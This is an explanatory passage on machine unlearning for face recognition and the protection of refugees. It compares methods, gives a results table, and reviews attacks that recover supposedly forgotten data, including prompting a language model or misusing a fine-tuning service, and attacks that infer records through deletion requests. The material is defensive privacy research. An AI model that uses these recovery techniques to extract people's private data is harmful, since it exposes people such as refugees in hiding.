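Approximate methods skip most of the retraining and adjust the finished model. One trains the model on the photographs again with random names attached. Another, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by changing the weights to increase the model's errors on the people whose data is being removed. These methods are fast, but they do not guarantee that the information is gone.

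Zakharov (2025), in *Face Identity Unlearning for Retrieval via Embedding Dispersion*, tested how well unlearning methods work on faces by trying to make a face recognition model, trained on photographs of celebrities, forget ten people at a time. One test checked whether the model could still match a new photograph to the right person on its training list. A second searched a gallery that included 75,000 photographs of strangers and checked whether the closest match showed the same person.

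| Method | Assigned to the right person | Closest match is the same person |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 98.2% | 98.2% |
| Random names | 0% | 98.2% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 97.9% |
| Boundary shrink, which relabels each face as a similar person | 5.3% | 92.5% |
| Hard dispersion, Zakharov's method | 1.3% | 56.3% |

On the first test, training with random names seemed to have removed everyone from the model, but the model could still be used to find them as easily as before. The training broke the link between each face and its name but left templates of the same person close together. A government searching for a refugee needs only those templates, because it can supply the name itself.

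Zakharov's method pushes the templates apart. If *θ* is the angle between two templates of the same person, their similarity is cos *θ*, and the method penalises the model by

$$\max(0,\ 0.2+\cos\theta)$$

Two photographs with a similarity of 0.6 add a penalty of 0.8, and the penalty disappears once their similarity falls to −0.2. The hard version applies this to the most similar photograph of the same person. In the celebrity test, the model's recognition of other people barely declined. But for the people it was meant to forget, the closest match was still the right person more than half the time, partly because the dataset contained near-duplicate photographs. Some people were also harder to forget than others, regardless of how many photographs they had, so a developer could not promise any particular refugee that the method would work for her.

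### Recovering what a model has supposedly forgotten

The same weakness affects tests of other kinds of models. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) notes that the usual tests look only at a model's outputs, so they cannot confirm that the information has left its inner layers. It proposes trying to restore the information from those layers. *PrivUn* (2026), a benchmark for language models, tests whether attackers can recover private details after unlearning, for instance by putting a few examples in the prompt. It notes that attackers can also use a commercial model's fine-tuning service to recover private data without seeing the weights.

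Unlearning can reveal who asked for it. *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes earlier attacks that identified whose data the developer had removed by comparing the model before and after unlearning. This information is dangerous if the only people who ask to leave a dataset are refugees in hiding. Removing a whole camp's data at once would reveal less about any one person's request, but it could still show who had been in the camp.

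Even perfectly retraining a model without the deleted records can expose people whose records remain. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) shows that for certain tasks, an attacker who controls a few records can reconstruct almost the whole dataset by requesting deletions. As a simpler example, suppose a service publishes the median age in a dataset with three real people, aged 20, 30 and 40, and two fake records added by the attacker, aged 90 and 91. The median is 40. When the attacker deletes both fake records, the median drops to 30, revealing two real ages. Most face recognition models do not output anything so simple, so it is unclear how far this danger applies to them. Developers should still limit who can request deletions in bulk and see each new version of the model.

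### Deleting a template or forgetting a face

Removing someone from a matching database is much easier than removing her from a model. Once staff delete her template, later searches can't match her finger or face. They also have to delete it from backups, or delete it again whenever they restore one. If she is still receiving aid, she needs another way to prove who she is, and she could enrol a second time without the system detecting it. These drawbacks are minor if people who would misuse the database might obtain it.

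Removing her photograph from a model's training data protects her far less. A face recognition model learns general features that distinguish faces, so it can recognise people it has never seen. Retraining a model without someone's photographs counts as perfect unlearning by the usual definition, but the retrained model can still match two pictures of her, as Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026) point out in *Damnatio Memoriae*.

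Removing the photographs still has value because it respects people who never agreed to the training and stops the developer from benefiting from coerced data. But a developer who wants to protect refugees from being found should start by deleting their templates from every searchable database.

Öztürk and colleagues tried to make a model stop recognising chosen people while still recognising everyone else. Their most effective method trains the model to map each photograph of a person to a different direction, almost at right angles to the others, so that no two match. It worked well when at least one of the two photographs being compared had been used in this training. This is only partly reassuring, because a hostile government may compare two photographs that the developer has never seen.

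The method also needs photographs of the people it is meant to protect, so someone would have to keep a list of refugees' faces. A ministry could avoid the altered model by downloading another one. If an aid agency used the altered model, the model would fail to recognise those refugees when they came for their rations.
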